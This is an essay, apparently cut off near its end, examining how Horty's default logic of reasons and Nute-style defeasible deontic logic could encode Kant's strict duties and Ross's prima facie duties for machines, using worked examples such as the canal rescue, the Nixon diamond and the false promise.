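# Default logics of reasons and defeasible deontic logic as a basis for machine duties

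## Perfect duties, prima facie duties and logics that allow exceptions

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its older systems, an obligation either holds or does not. Since about 1980, computer scientists and philosophers have also worked on defeasible logics, in which general rules can have exceptions. Two kinds of defeasible logic concern moral duties. Default logics of reasons, which the philosopher John Horty built on earlier work by the computer scientist Ray Reiter, treat a moral reason as a rule that supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. Defeasible deontic logic, which goes back to the logician Donald Nute, combines rules that have no exceptions with rules that contrary evidence can block.

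Logics that allow exceptions have attracted people who want to build machines with duties, partly because a computer can run the rules and a person can then see which rule prevailed. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright proposes such a logic for autonomous machines that must obey laws that sometimes conflict.

Duties that are not supposed to give way are difficult for a logic that allows exceptions. Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), held that some duties are strict. The logic may be unable to express such a duty, or may express only a weaker version of it. Whether either problem arises, and which one, depends a good deal on what "strict" means.

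### Kant's test and his two kinds of duty

A maxim is the principle a person acts on, and it usually specifies an act, its circumstances and its purpose. A maxim passes the universal law test if a person can will it while also willing that everyone act on it. Kant imagines a man who needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay, knowing that he never will. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the man could not get a loan by making one. He cannot will both the maxim and that everyone act on it, so he may not act on it.

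Some maxims fail for a different reason. We can conceive of a world in which nobody helps anybody, and Kant thinks the human race could get along in it. But nobody can will such a world, because everyone may at some point need help. Kant connects strict or narrow duty with maxims that we cannot even conceive of as universal laws, and wide duty with maxims that we can conceive of as universal laws but cannot will.

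This roughly matches an older division into perfect and imperfect duties. In a footnote, Kant defines a perfect duty as one that "permits no exception to the advantage of inclination", inclination being what a person happens to want. An imperfect duty is a duty to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant explains that here the law commands the maxim and not the action. It therefore leaves people latitude in how they pursue the end and how much they do for it.

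### Three things "strict" can mean

Someone who calls a Kantian duty strict may mean that it allows no exception for inclination, which is the definition in the footnote. Kant goes on to say that a person who breaks such a duty does not want his maxim to become a universal law. He wants the opposite law to stay in force for everybody else and makes an exception for himself, perhaps only this once. This reduces the universality of the principle to "mere general validity". The passage is awkward for defenders of defeasible logic, since those logics offer roughly that, a rule that holds generally with some exceptions, although the exceptions Kant complains about are ones that people make for themselves because it suits them. He is not discussing a rule that yields to another duty.

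"Strict" may also mean that the duty leaves no latitude. In *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, Galvin (2025) gives the example of someone who owes a colleague five dollars and may pay in cash or by cheque, but must pay the full amount. Kindness to the same colleague leaves open both what to do, such as carrying her luggage or driving her to the airport, and how much to do.

The most demanding claim is that nothing can defeat a perfect duty, not even another duty. Neither the footnote nor the remarks on latitude commit Kant to that. A duty to repay a loan on Friday might hold regardless of what the debtor wants and leave no latitude, yet still give way to a duty to save a life. Kant had a reason to reject this possibility, since he denied that duties can conflict at all, but that denial is a further doctrine that does not follow from the definition of a perfect duty.

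The definition in the footnote may not separate perfect duties from imperfect ones. The table of differences in the Kant Lexicon's *Perfect duties* lists exceptions for inclination as only a "possible" feature of imperfect duties, because interpreters disagree about it. Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld hold what Galvin calls the rigorist reading, on which a person may pass up a chance to help only when another duty conflicts with helping or, Timmermann adds, when helping is impossible. They rely on one sentence in which Kant says that latitude permits a person only to limit one maxim of duty by another, as love of one's parents may limit love of one's neighbour, and not to make exceptions to the maxim.

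Galvin defends the latitudinal reading, on which people may sometimes decline to help for the sake of their own projects. He reads the remark about parents as an example of how someone can hold back without abandoning the maxim, and he notes that Kant elsewhere describes latitude without any such restriction. The word "only" in Kant's sentence is hard to reconcile with this interpretation. His other argument seems stronger. If the rigorists are right, the remaining latitude is mostly a choice of means, which the man with the five-dollar debt also has. Anyone who writes these duties as rules has to choose between the two readings, because "Help whenever you can, unless another duty prevents it" is about right on the rigorist reading but far too demanding on Galvin's.

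### Ross and the duty that can be outweighed

The idea that a duty can have real force and still be overridden comes mainly from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) considers a person who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Ross has no doubt that this person may break it. His contemporary G. E. Moore would have explained this by the greater good that results. Ross thinks the reason is that relieving distress is, in those circumstances, "more of a duty" than keeping the promise.

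Ross uses a numerical example to show that the two explanations differ. Keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, to whom the agent has promised nothing. On Moore's theory, the agent ought to break the promise. Ross expects hardly anyone to believe this, and thinks only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise.

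Ross defines a prima facie duty as a characteristic that an act has because it is an act of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise. The act would be one's duty proper if it were not also of some other kind that matters morally. Ross apologises for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may be mistaken, and he means something objective in the situation. He compares a prima facie duty to gravity, since a body tends to move towards another body but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it.

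Ross's list of prima facie duties covers keeping promises, reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. He considers not harming others a stricter duty than doing good, but he has no formula for ranking the whole list. A person has to study the situation and form an opinion about which duty is more pressing, and that opinion may be wrong.

A defeated duty also leaves a residue of regret, apology and repair. A person who rightly breaks a promise in order to help someone in distress still recognises the promise. Such a person, Ross writes, feels "compunction" rather than shame or repentance, and he ought to make it up somehow to the person he promised.

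Ross read Kant as saying that perfect duties, such as keeping promises, admit no exception in favour of imperfect ones, such as relieving distress. This is weaker than saying that nothing can defeat a perfect duty, because it leaves open what happens when two promises conflict.

### Two promises and an explosion

Deontic logicians have a standard example of conflicting obligations. In the version in *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023), someone has promised one friend, Jones, to meet him now and has promised another friend, Smith, not to meet Jones now. If *a* stands for "the meeting with Jones takes place" and O(*a*) means "it ought to be that *a*", the two promises give O(*a*) and O(not *a*).

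In standard deontic logic, O(*a*) and O(not *a*) cannot both be true, for reasons the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets out in full. A possible world is acceptable if everything obligatory happens in it, and the system assumes that there is at least one such world. O(*a*) is true when *a* holds in every acceptable world. If O(*a*) and O(not *a*) were both true, the meeting would both take place and not take place in that world.

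So the system counts the two promises as a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. An obvious remedy is to drop the principle that obligations cannot conflict. It does not work, as a short derivation in Wright shows. Here *b* is any statement at all, say "the post office burns down":

1. O(*a*), from the promise to Jones.
2. O(not *a*), from the promise to Smith.
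3. O(*a* and not *a*), because if each of two things ought to be, both together ought to be.
4. "*a* and not *a*" entails *b*, because a contradiction entails everything.
5. O(*b*), because whatever follows from something that ought to be also ought to be.

Two incompatible promises have made arson obligatory, along with everything else. Logicians call this the deontic explosion.

Rejecting the third line, which looks like the weak spot, is not enough to avoid the result. Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, reaches the same result from two inferences that most people would accept. If drivers ought to keep below fifty miles per hour, they ought to keep below a hundred. And if Smith, a pacifist, ought to fight or do public service, and ought not to fight, then he ought to do public service. The first kind of inference takes us from O(*a*) to O(*a* or *b*), and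 the second from O(*a* or *b*) and O(not *a*) to O(*b*).

A good logic of conflicting obligations should therefore meet competing demands. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) takes three of them from the logician Lou Goble: conflicts must be consistent, they must not cause explosion, and ordinary arguments that seem valid must still come out as plausible. Nair proves that no logic in the usual sense can keep both the driver's and Smith's inferences without the explosion. The proof relies on cut, which lets a conclusion serve as a premise for further conclusions, and monotonicity, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Nair holds that deductive logic needs both properties, but that good reasoning may lack at least one of them.

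### Taking a conclusion back

In most everyday reasoning, new premises can remove old conclusions. A logic that allows this is called nonmonotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of someone who sees wet streets and infers that it has rained. The person then remembers that today is the day for street cleaning, notices that the roofs are dry, and takes the inference back, although the streets are still wet.

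Ross's promise fits the same pattern. It follows from the promise alone that one ought to go, but this no longer follows once the accident is added. Such logics can contain two rules that clash in a given case without entailing every statement, because they never combine the clashing conclusions into one set. When neither rule is stronger, a cautious logic draws neither conclusion, while a bold one selects a consistent set of conclusions and reasons from it. Wright favours bold logics for law because a court has to decide.

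### Outweighed, undercut, out of scope, broken

Suppose that the friend in Ross's example ends up waiting alone. At least four different things may have happened.

- *A stronger duty outweighed the promise.* There was an accident, and the person stopped to help. The promise counted in favour of going, and something else counted for more.
- *Something undercut the promise.* The friend had obtained it by a lie, say. Nothing now speaks against going, but the promise no longer speaks for it.
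- *The case was outside the scope of the promise.* It was a promise to come if the weather was dry, and it rained.
- *The promise was binding and the person broke it.* He preferred to stay at home. The duty remains in force, and he has violated it.

The philosopher John Pollock introduced the distinction between outweighing and undercutting for reasons to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* connects undercutting with work on reasons for action by Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy, who describe considerations that exclude or disable a reason. Breaking a promise violates an obligation without defeating it. This may create new obligations, such as an obligation to apologise. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations because they apply only when someone has broken, or is going to break, another obligation.

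An onlooker could not tell these cases apart by watching the friend wait. Sometimes the rules don't settle which case it is either. Wright discusses a legal system in which one statute requires the punishment of anyone who intentionally kills and another forbids the punishment of minors. If a minor intentionally kills someone, the court could rewrite the homicide statute to cover only killers who are not minors, or it could keep both statutes and rank the protection of minors higher. The minor goes unpunished either way, but the rewritten homicide statute does not apply to the minor at all, whereas under the ranking it applies and is overridden.

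Rewriting a rule to build its exceptions into its condition will appeal to a Kantian, because the narrower rule can hold without exception over everything it still covers. It can also look like a trick, because any duty, including Ross's, becomes exceptionless if every defeater may go into the condition. In practice, nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, since many lie in situations that nobody has yet met or imagined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem about laws of nature, and it also applies to moral rules.

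### Three questions to ask of a duty

The verdict in a case therefore says little about whether a logic has kept a duty strict. Three questions get further.

For Ross, any prima facie duty can defeat another if it is weighty enough in the circumstances. Kant's footnote rules out exceptions in favour of inclination, and what else he excludes is a matter of interpretation. The footnote is incompatible with a logic in which a duty yields to the agent's convenience, but it may be compatible with one in which a duty yields only to other duties.

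Ross holds that when a duty is overridden, the agent still feels compunction and owes the friend something. If the duty never covered the case, nothing need remain, so whether anything does is some evidence of which of the four situations a logic has represented.

Allowing exceptions raises the question of who may add defeaters. The man who makes the false promise adds one himself, for his own benefit, while counting on everybody else to keep the rule. Wright's proposal gives a legitimate public authority the power to settle conflicts between laws. Ross leaves the weighing to each person's judgement, though he sees it as finding out which duty is more pressing, not as making new exceptions. With a machine, the power to add defeaters may belong to the programmer who writes the rules, to whoever supplies the training examples, or to the machine itself if it can revise its rules as it learns.

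## A lunch promise and a drowning friend: moral reasons as default rules

Suppose you have promised to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. You can't both rescue him and get to lunch. It seems obvious that you ought to rescue Max, but less obvious how the two reasons produce that answer. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, grant that the reason to rescue Max is weightier, but they doubt that weighing fully explains the answer. Before weighing the reasons, you may have to work out whether the two acts are incompatible, using other reasons such as what you know about the buses. Some reasons also stop counting without being outweighed. Horty's default logic is meant to cover all of this.

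### Reiter's rules and the Nixon diamond

*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) presents a logic for reasoning with incomplete information. Each of its default rules has a premise, a condition and a conclusion. For example, "birds fly" becomes the rule that if something is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that it flies, we conclude that it flies.

The condition makes the rules awkward to apply, because what one can consistently suppose depends on what else one concludes. Reiter's solution, set out in *Reiter's logic for default reasoning*, is to propose a whole set of conclusions and then test it. One starts from the facts, applies every rule whose premise has been reached and whose condition the proposed set does not contradict, and adds whatever follows logically. If the result is exactly the proposed set, that set is an extension.

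Some theories have several extensions. In the standard example, the Nixon diamond, all we know about Richard Nixon is that he is a Quaker and a Republican. One default lets us infer from his being a Quaker that he is a pacifist, and another lets us infer from his being a Republican that he is not. The theory therefore has one extension in which Nixon is a pacifist and another in which he isn't. In a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, the logician Richmond Thomason (2012) points out that having several extensions conflicts with the usual idea of logical consequence, on which a set of premises has one set of consequences.

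One remedy is to rewrite the rules so they don't interfere with each other. Reiter and Criscuolo (1981), in *On Interacting Defaults*, did this by giving some defaults a more complicated form, and found that the resulting theories may have no extension. Horty instead keeps the rules simple and ranks them.

### Computing the case

In the version that Horty gives in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, a default theory has three parts. W is a set of facts, D is a set of defaults, and < is a priority order that says which defaults are stronger than which. The order may leave two defaults unranked. For the canal case, W contains the facts that you promised and that Max is drowning, and D contains two defaults:

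- **Promise:** if you promised to meet Emma, meet her.
- **Rescue:** if Max is drowning, rescue him and do not meet Emma.

The Rescue rule has to mention Emma because Horty's test for defeat compares the two conclusions directly, without checking whether the facts allow both acts.

A scenario is any selection of defaults that you might rely on. Relative to a scenario, a default is

- *triggered* if the facts, together with the conclusions of the selected defaults, entail its premise;
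- *conflicted* if the facts and those conclusions entail the negation of its own conclusion;
- *defeated* if some triggered default is stronger and has a conclusion that entails the negation of its own;
- *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. Apart from a complication about circular rules, the stable scenarios are the ones Horty calls proper. An extension is the set of everything that follows from the facts W and the conclusions of a proper scenario S, written Th(W ∪ Conc(S)).

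Before you reach the canal, only Promise is triggered. Relying on no defaults is not a stable scenario, because it leaves out Promise, which is binding. If you rely on Promise, it is still binding and nothing else is, so that scenario is stable. It gives the only extension, in which you meet Emma.

Once Max is in the water, there are four scenarios to check. A scenario is stable when the defaults that bind are exactly those listed for it in the first column.

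| Scenario | Binding, with no ranking | Binding, with Rescue stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Promise and Rescue | Rescue |
| Promise | Promise | None |
| Rescue | Rescue | Rescue |
| Promise and Rescue | None | None |

If neither default is ranked above the other, relying on Promise makes Rescue conflicted, and relying on Rescue makes Promise conflicted. Both scenarios are stable, so the theory has two extensions, as in the Nixon example. In one of them, you go to lunch instead of rescuing Max from the canal.

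If Rescue ranks above Promise, it defeats Promise even in the scenario that contains Promise alone. Max is drowning whichever defaults you rely on, so Rescue is triggered there too, and its conclusion rules out meeting Emma. The only stable scenario left contains Rescue alone, and in its extension you rescue Max and miss lunch.

The complication about circular rules comes from defaults such as "if A, then A". With no facts, relying on this default gives you A, and A triggers the default, so the scenario is stable even though nothing else supports A. Horty therefore also requires a proper scenario to be grounded in the facts. Some theories have no proper scenario, for example when one default supports A and a stronger one makes A a reason for not-A.

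Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered default. Promise is still triggered when Rescue defeats it, so your promise is still a reason to go to lunch. Thomason describes reasons as the premises of defaults that one actually uses, and on that description the promise would stop being a reason once Rescue defeated it. Horty's definition is closer to the view of Ross, who thought that an outweighed duty keeps some force.

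A ranking is cruder than a set of weights, though. Nair and Horty describe a man whose distant relative is getting married at an inconvenient time of year. He would make the trip to see both of his old aunts, but not to see only one. Under a ranking, the inconvenience is compared with each aunt separately, so he stays home. Someone can add a default for the two aunts together and rank it higher, but Nair and Horty know of no successful account of how its rank should depend on the ranks of the separate defaults. This crudeness may be an advantage for a strict duty. If a promise outranks each of a dozen small conveniences, it defeats all twelve together unless somebody writes a rule for the combination.

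### Reasoning about the ranking, and removing a reason

So far the ranking has been taken as given. Nair and Horty mention several possible sources for it. Information about penguins takes precedence over information about birds because it is more specific, a meteorologist's forecast beats a passer-by's because it is more reliable, and a colonel's order beats a major's because the colonel has more authority. People also argue about which reasons are stronger, especially in law, and give further reasons for their answers.

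To allow for this, Horty lets statements about priority appear among the facts and as conclusions of defaults. The ranking then depends on which defaults prevail, which in turn depends on the ranking, so he uses Reiter's method of choosing a scenario, reading off the ranking it supports, and checking whether the scenario is proper under that ranking. Suppose a historian tells you that the Quaker rule is the stronger guide to Nixon, a journalist tells you that the Republican rule is, and you trust the historian more. The historian's ranking defeats the journalist's, so the Quaker rule defeats the Republican one, and in the only extension Nixon is a pacifist. Horty works through a bare version of this example with five defaults.

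His second addition deals with undercutting. He gives each default a name and adds a predicate, Out, so that one default's conclusion can be that another is excluded from consideration. The only change to the definition of "triggered" is that an excluded default cannot be triggered.

Horty's example is Colin's dilemma, which he takes from Joseph Raz. Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers a good education, but sending him there might undermine support for public education. Colin has promised his wife to consider only reasons that bear on their son's interests. In Horty's simplified version there are three defaults:

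- **Education:** if the school provides a good education, send him.
- **Public schools:** if sending him would undermine public education, do not send him.
- **Exclusion:** if the public-schools default does not concern the son's welfare, it is out.

The premises of all three defaults are among the facts. Exclusion is triggered and nothing contradicts its conclusion, so the public-schools default is excluded. It can no longer be triggered, so it can neither bind Colin nor defeat another default. Education is then unopposed, and in the only extension Colin sends his son to the school. The result does not depend on whether a good education matters more than public schooling, because nobody has ranked the two.

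The same device separates two of the ways Emma may end up eating alone. If you stopped for Max, Promise is triggered but defeated. If Emma lied to get the promise from you, another default can exclude Promise, and then the promise is not a reason at all. A perfect duty might work a little like Colin's promise to his wife, by excluding inclination instead of outweighing it.

Horty and John Pollock disagree about how strong an excluder has to be. Pollock held that an undercutter cannot be weaker than the reason it undercuts. Horty drops this condition, so a weak default can exclude a strong one that it could not outweigh.

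### From extensions to oughts

Horty derives oughts from extensions in two ways. You ought to do something if *some* extension contains it, or, on the stricter version, only if *every* extension does. With Rescue ranked above Promise there is only one extension, so on both versions you ought to rescue Max.

The two definitions of "ought" give different results when reasons tie. Nair and Horty imagine someone who has inadvertently promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins, who would be equally disappointed by a cancellation. There is one extension for each twin. If an ought needs support from only one extension, you ought to dine with the first twin and you ought to dine with the second, which is a moral conflict. If it needs support from every extension, you ought to dine with one or the other, but you have no duty to dine with either twin in particular.

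The version that allows conflicts does not bring back the deontic explosion. Deriving an obligation to commit arson from two conflicting obligations would require combining conclusions from different extensions, which Horty's definition does not allow. Smith the pacifist still has a duty to do public service, because his two obligations are compatible and belong to the same extension.

The stricter version also has a problem. In an example from Horty, you want to put down a large deposit on a yacht, and you will lose it unless you inherit half a million dollars. Your brother says your father is leaving his half million to him and your mother is leaving hers to you. Your sister says your mother's money is going to her and your father's to you. You find them equally reliable, so there are two extensions, and you inherit half a million in both. But each extension rests on testimony that the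 other contradicts, and both siblings may be wrong. Horty thinks agreement among extensions is sometimes good evidence and sometimes not, and leaves open how to tell when it is.

According to Thomason, Horty shows that the arguments against genuine moral conflicts fail, and that both derivations are viable. Thomason doubts that either is enough for an agent who has to act. The agent needs a specific plan, and what several plans have in common may not be a plan. For example, an agent who knows only that it should dine with one twin or the other still doesn't know which restaurant to go to.

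### Context and principles

Jonathan Dancy has argued for particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on a stock of principles. Its main support is holism about reasons, which holds that a consideration can be a reason in one case and not in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way.

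Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, uses exclusion in default logic to show where this argument goes wrong. Normally, if an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. If you have taken a drug that makes everything look red, a second default excludes the first, and the object's look is no longer a reason. If you have also taken an antidote, a third default excludes the second, and the look is a reason again. What counts as a reason changes with the context, as Dancy says, but the rules stay the same, so holism alone does not lead to particularism.

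Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reach the same conclusion without default logic, using Kant as one example. On their reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Kant thinks that making someone happy counts in favour of an act if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and counts for nothing otherwise. That makes him a holist about happiness who still accepts moral principles. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that hold are "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good is the same thing as being non-malicious pleasure, then it is no accident that pleasure is good only when it isn't malicious.

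Particularists use the word "default" in their own sense. If anything can be a reason in the right context, even the colour of someone's shoelaces, then pain seems to have no more claim to be a reason than shoelaces do. Dancy avoids this by saying that some reasons "arrive switched on" and need no further fact to enable them. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that these reasons can't be distinguished from the rest. Suppose that pain counts against an act unless it is part of some excellence, such as an athletic one, or part of a deserved punishment. Then the pain can count only if neither condition holds, and that is a further fact, so any reason that can be defeated needs an enabler.

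This seems right as a claim about what makes something a reason, but I doubt that it counts against Horty's logic. The rule "if an act causes pain, and the pain is not deserved, avoid it" applies only once you have established that the pain is not deserved. Horty can write a default that is triggered by the pain alone, and a separate default that excludes it when there is evidence that the pain is deserved. The two approaches can give different answers when someone doesn't know all the facts.

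Another criticism comes from the study of generics, generalisations such as "tigers are striped" that remain true despite exceptions. In *Moral Principles as Generics* (2023), Ravi Thakral argues that "stealing is wrong" is a generic. You can't tell from a generic how many cases conform to it. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true although only about one tick in a hundred does, whereas "books are paperbacks" is false although most books are. A true generic therefore gives little support for a conclusion about a particular tick or theft. Thakral says that Horty needs to explain why we may presume that a given case follows the rule. He suspects that the presumption feels natural only because people tend to mistake generics for universal claims.

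I find this more convincing for beliefs about birds than for promises. Under Promise, having promised counts in favour of going to lunch, and it could do so even if most promises happened to be outweighed. That is different from predicting that you will go, or that most people in your position ought to. Thakral himself notes that stealing would still be wrong if most actual thefts turned out to be exceptional or blameless. His view also leaves room for principles that are arguably exceptionless, such as the one against torturing babies, which he compares to "bishops move diagonally". He expects committed Kantians to reject his account of more ordinary principles.

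### Learning a default

None of this explains where defaults come from. A legislature can draft them for a body of regulations, but a person has to learn them, and Thomason doubts that anyone knows how people do this. There is a good model of how people learn probabilities, but a default is not a probability, even a very high one. Suppose you accept that promises are a reason to act and then meet a promise that seems to give you no reason. You could keep the default and treat the case as an exception, or take the case as evidence that the default was wrong. Thomason thinks nobody has a good account of the difference, and anyone who wants an artificial agent to learn its defaults from experience needs one.

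Adam Lerner and Sarah-Jane Leslie, as Thakral reports, offer part of an answer. They take moral generics to express a characteristic connection that explains why particular acts are wrong. Their example of a false generic is that sex outside religiously consecrated marriage is wrong. On their view, this generic is false because it isn't the best explanation of what is wrong in the cases that are wrong, so the harmless cases are not exceptions to a true rule. This gives a test to someone who can already judge the cases and compare explanations of them, but it leaves open how a learner with a few dozen examples should decide when to give up a rule.

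### Whether a default can be immune

In the basic theory, only a stronger default can defeat a default, so one with nothing ranked above it cannot be defeated. But if a second default of the same or incomparable rank opposes it, there will still be an extension in which you act on the second. To win every direct clash, a duty must outrank everything that directly opposes it, and two duties that oppose each other cannot both do that. A duty that cannot be defeated also stays that way only until someone adds a stronger default to D that opposes it.

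The logic also doesn't restrict the content of the stronger default. "If you would rather stay at home, stay at home" is a well-formed default, and anyone can rank it above Promise. Kant's ban on exceptions for the sake of inclination would have to come from the people who choose and rank the defaults.

Once defaults can exclude one another, even the highest-ranked default can lose, because a weaker one can exclude it. Horty tentatively suggests protecting a default by adding to its conclusion that it is not excluded. He says this yields a single proper scenario, in which the protected default prevails. But on his definitions as stated, there seems to be a second, which relies on the excluding default alone. There the protected default is excluded, so it is not triggered and cannot defeat the excluding one. It would be safer to add to the facts that the default is not excluded, since this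 would conflict with the excluding default in every scenario.

One could also move the duty itself into the facts. Suppose that W contains both your promise and the statement "if you promised to meet Emma, you meet her". W now entails that you meet her, so rescue is conflicted in every scenario, however highly it ranks, and Max drowns. Nothing can override the duty, but if you make two promises of this kind that conflict, W contradicts itself and the only extension contains every statement. The same thing happens if you break your promise and someone adds to W that you stayed at home. A duty that nobody can break without contradiction looks more like a law of nature than a law for people. Both of Horty's derivations of ought have a related oddity. Because every extension contains the facts, including that Max is drowning, the derivations, read literally, imply that he ought to be drowning.

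Putting only the protection into W, as a ranking and a statement that the default is not out, avoids the contradiction when you stay at home. But staying at home then conflicts with Promise in every scenario, so the theory no longer implies that you ought to have gone.

After the rescue, your promise to Emma leaves a residue in the form of a defeated reason. The extension contains no duty to ring her and apologise unless D includes a default for that. An excluded promise does not remain even as a defeated reason.

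Only whoever writes W and D can add defeaters. If the agent can reason about priorities, it can also conclude that one duty outranks another, but only from defaults it already has. No default can overturn a ranking that someone has placed among the facts.

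## A false promise and a call for help: strict and defeasible rules for Kant's two kinds of duty

Horty's logic has one kind of rule for all duties. Defeasible deontic logic looks better suited to Kant because it has both strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which other rules can override. The natural proposal is to write perfect duties, such as "do not promise falsely", as strict rules, and imperfect duties, such as "help those in need", as defeasible rules.

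### Definite and defeasible proof

Donald Nute's defeasible logic, as Antoniou, Billington and colleagues present it in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, starts from a set of facts and three kinds of rule. *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) suggests reading the rules' conclusions as "definitely", "defeasibly" and "maybe".

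- A *strict rule* works as in ordinary logic: emus are birds.
- A *defeasible rule* supports its conclusion unless contrary evidence blocks it: birds typically fly.
- A *defeater* can only block a conclusion: a heavy animal may not be able to fly. Learning that a bird is heavy stops us from concluding that it flies, but does not let us conclude that it doesn't.

A superiority relation says which of two rules with opposite conclusions is stronger.

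There are two ways to prove something. A definite proof uses only facts and strict rules, and nobody needs to look at the evidence on the other side. Anything with a definite proof also counts as defeasibly proved. Otherwise, a defeasible proof has to meet three conditions:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule supports the conclusion, and all its premises have at least a defeasible proof.
2. The opposite conclusion demonstrably has no definite proof.
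3. Every rule against the conclusion, including every defeater, either has a premise that demonstrably cannot be proved or loses to a stronger rule that supports the conclusion and whose premises hold.

The stronger rule in the third condition can be a different one for each opposing rule. In an example from Antoniou and colleagues, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which both suggest that it is a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which both suggest that it isn't. If the rule about monotremes is stronger than the one about eggs, and the rule about fur is stronger than the one about bills, the platypus is a mammal, even though neither supporting rule is stronger than both opposing rules.

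When two defeasible rules conflict and neither is stronger, the logic supports neither conclusion, so it would not produce the two extensions that Horty's logic gives in the Nixon example.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) adds obligations and permissions to defeasible logic. One of its rules makes a customer who sends a purchase order defeasibly obliged to pay. If the customer doesn't pay, the theory contains both the obligation and the fact that he hasn't paid, which is a violation, not a contradiction. So the logic can represent a broken duty, which was difficult when the duty was one of Horty's facts.

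They also explain why an exception should often be a permission or a defeater. Suppose one rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights and a second rule covers lights with a "U-turn permitted" sign. If the second rule were stronger and imposed an obligation, every driver who reached the sign would have to make a U-turn. A permission or a defeater removes the prohibition and leaves the driver free to go straight.

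### Borrowing for a friend

Suppose that your friend needs money for an operation. You have none, and the only person who would lend you any wants a promise of repayment that you know you will not keep. Governatori and colleagues leave out strict rules for simplicity, so the encoding has to use the older logic, with "you must help" and "you must not promise falsely" as statements for the rules to prove. It needs three rules:

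- **Honesty** (strict): you must not promise falsely.
- **Help** (defeasible): if your friend is in need, you must help.
- **Release** (strict): if you must not promise falsely, and only a false promise would let you help, then it is not the case that you must help.

The facts are that your friend is in need and that only a false promise would raise the money. Honesty has no premises, so it is definite that you must not promise falsely. Both premises of Release therefore hold, so it is also definite that you don't have to help. Help still applies because your friend is in need, but its conclusion fails the second condition for a defeasible proof. So you must not make the promise, and you have no duty to raise the money.

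If an honest loan becomes available, the second fact is no longer true, Release does not apply, and you must help. These results all seem to fit Kant's view, and they don't require ranking honesty above helping. Ranking Help above the other two rules would not change them, because priorities never affect definite conclusions.

Without Release, the theory would imply both that you must help and that you must not use the only means of helping, because the rules as written don't make those two statements opposites. Horty's Rescue rule had to mention Emma for much the same reason.

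Once the duty to help your friend is defeated, you can't conclude from the theory that you owe your friend help, or even an apology. Governatori and colleagues include chains in which breaking one obligation activates another, but a chain starts only from a proved obligation, and the obligation to help is never proved here.

Honesty, although a strict rule, can also be blocked if it has a premise that is proved only defeasibly. Suppose the rule says that if you will not repay, you must not promise to, and you infer that you won't repay from a defeasible rule that people this deep in debt normally don't. Antoniou and colleagues point out that a strict rule whose premises have only a defeasible proof behaves exactly like a defeasible rule, and is not automatically stronger than other rules. A new defeasible rule that lifts the prohibition when a friend needs the money would then block it, unless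 somebody had ranked Honesty higher. Antoniou and colleagues admit that this double use of strict rules may look confusing, and they show how to rewrite any theory so that the two uses are separate. The rewritten theory has the same conclusions as the old one, so the prohibition can still be blocked.

### When two strict rules clash

Suppose you have made two promises, to pay a lender tonight and to pay a surgeon tonight, but you have enough money to keep only one. If promises are perfect duties, both rules are strict, and both duties are definite. With a further strict rule that if you must pay the lender, you do not have to pay the surgeon, the theory implies both that you must pay the surgeon and that you do not have to.

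Ranking the surgeon first doesn't help, since both conclusions are definite. Antoniou and colleagues prove that, if the ranking has no cycles, a theory can support a statement and its negation only when it supports both definitely. The strict rules, which are meant for perfect duties, can therefore produce contradictions that defeasible rules alone cannot.

Unlike in standard deontic logic, the two promises don't make arson obligatory, because a conclusion in this logic needs a fact or rule that specifically supports it. The contradiction therefore doesn't spread, but you still don't know whom to pay.

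Relying on Kant's philosophy of law, Wright argues that a logic for legal duties should expose inconsistencies like this one, not settle them quietly, so that somebody can qualify the duties explicitly and remove the conflict. On this view the contradiction is useful because it shows the author of the rules that at least one of them is wrong as it stands. It is less useful to a machine that encounters the conflict at the surgeon's door and has nobody to ask.

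The problem would be much smaller if all perfect duties were prohibitions. A person who does nothing will usually neither make a false promise nor kill anyone. But debts and promises require people to act, and two required actions can easily be incompatible. Strict rules are therefore safer for Kant's ban on false promises than for the duty to keep one's promises.

### Ten calls for help

The proposal's defeasible rule has a different problem. Suppose ten people ask for your help this month. The rule applies to each request, so you have ten duties unless something blocks it. If you turn down the tenth person because you would like an evening to yourself, you violate a duty, however much you did for the other nine.

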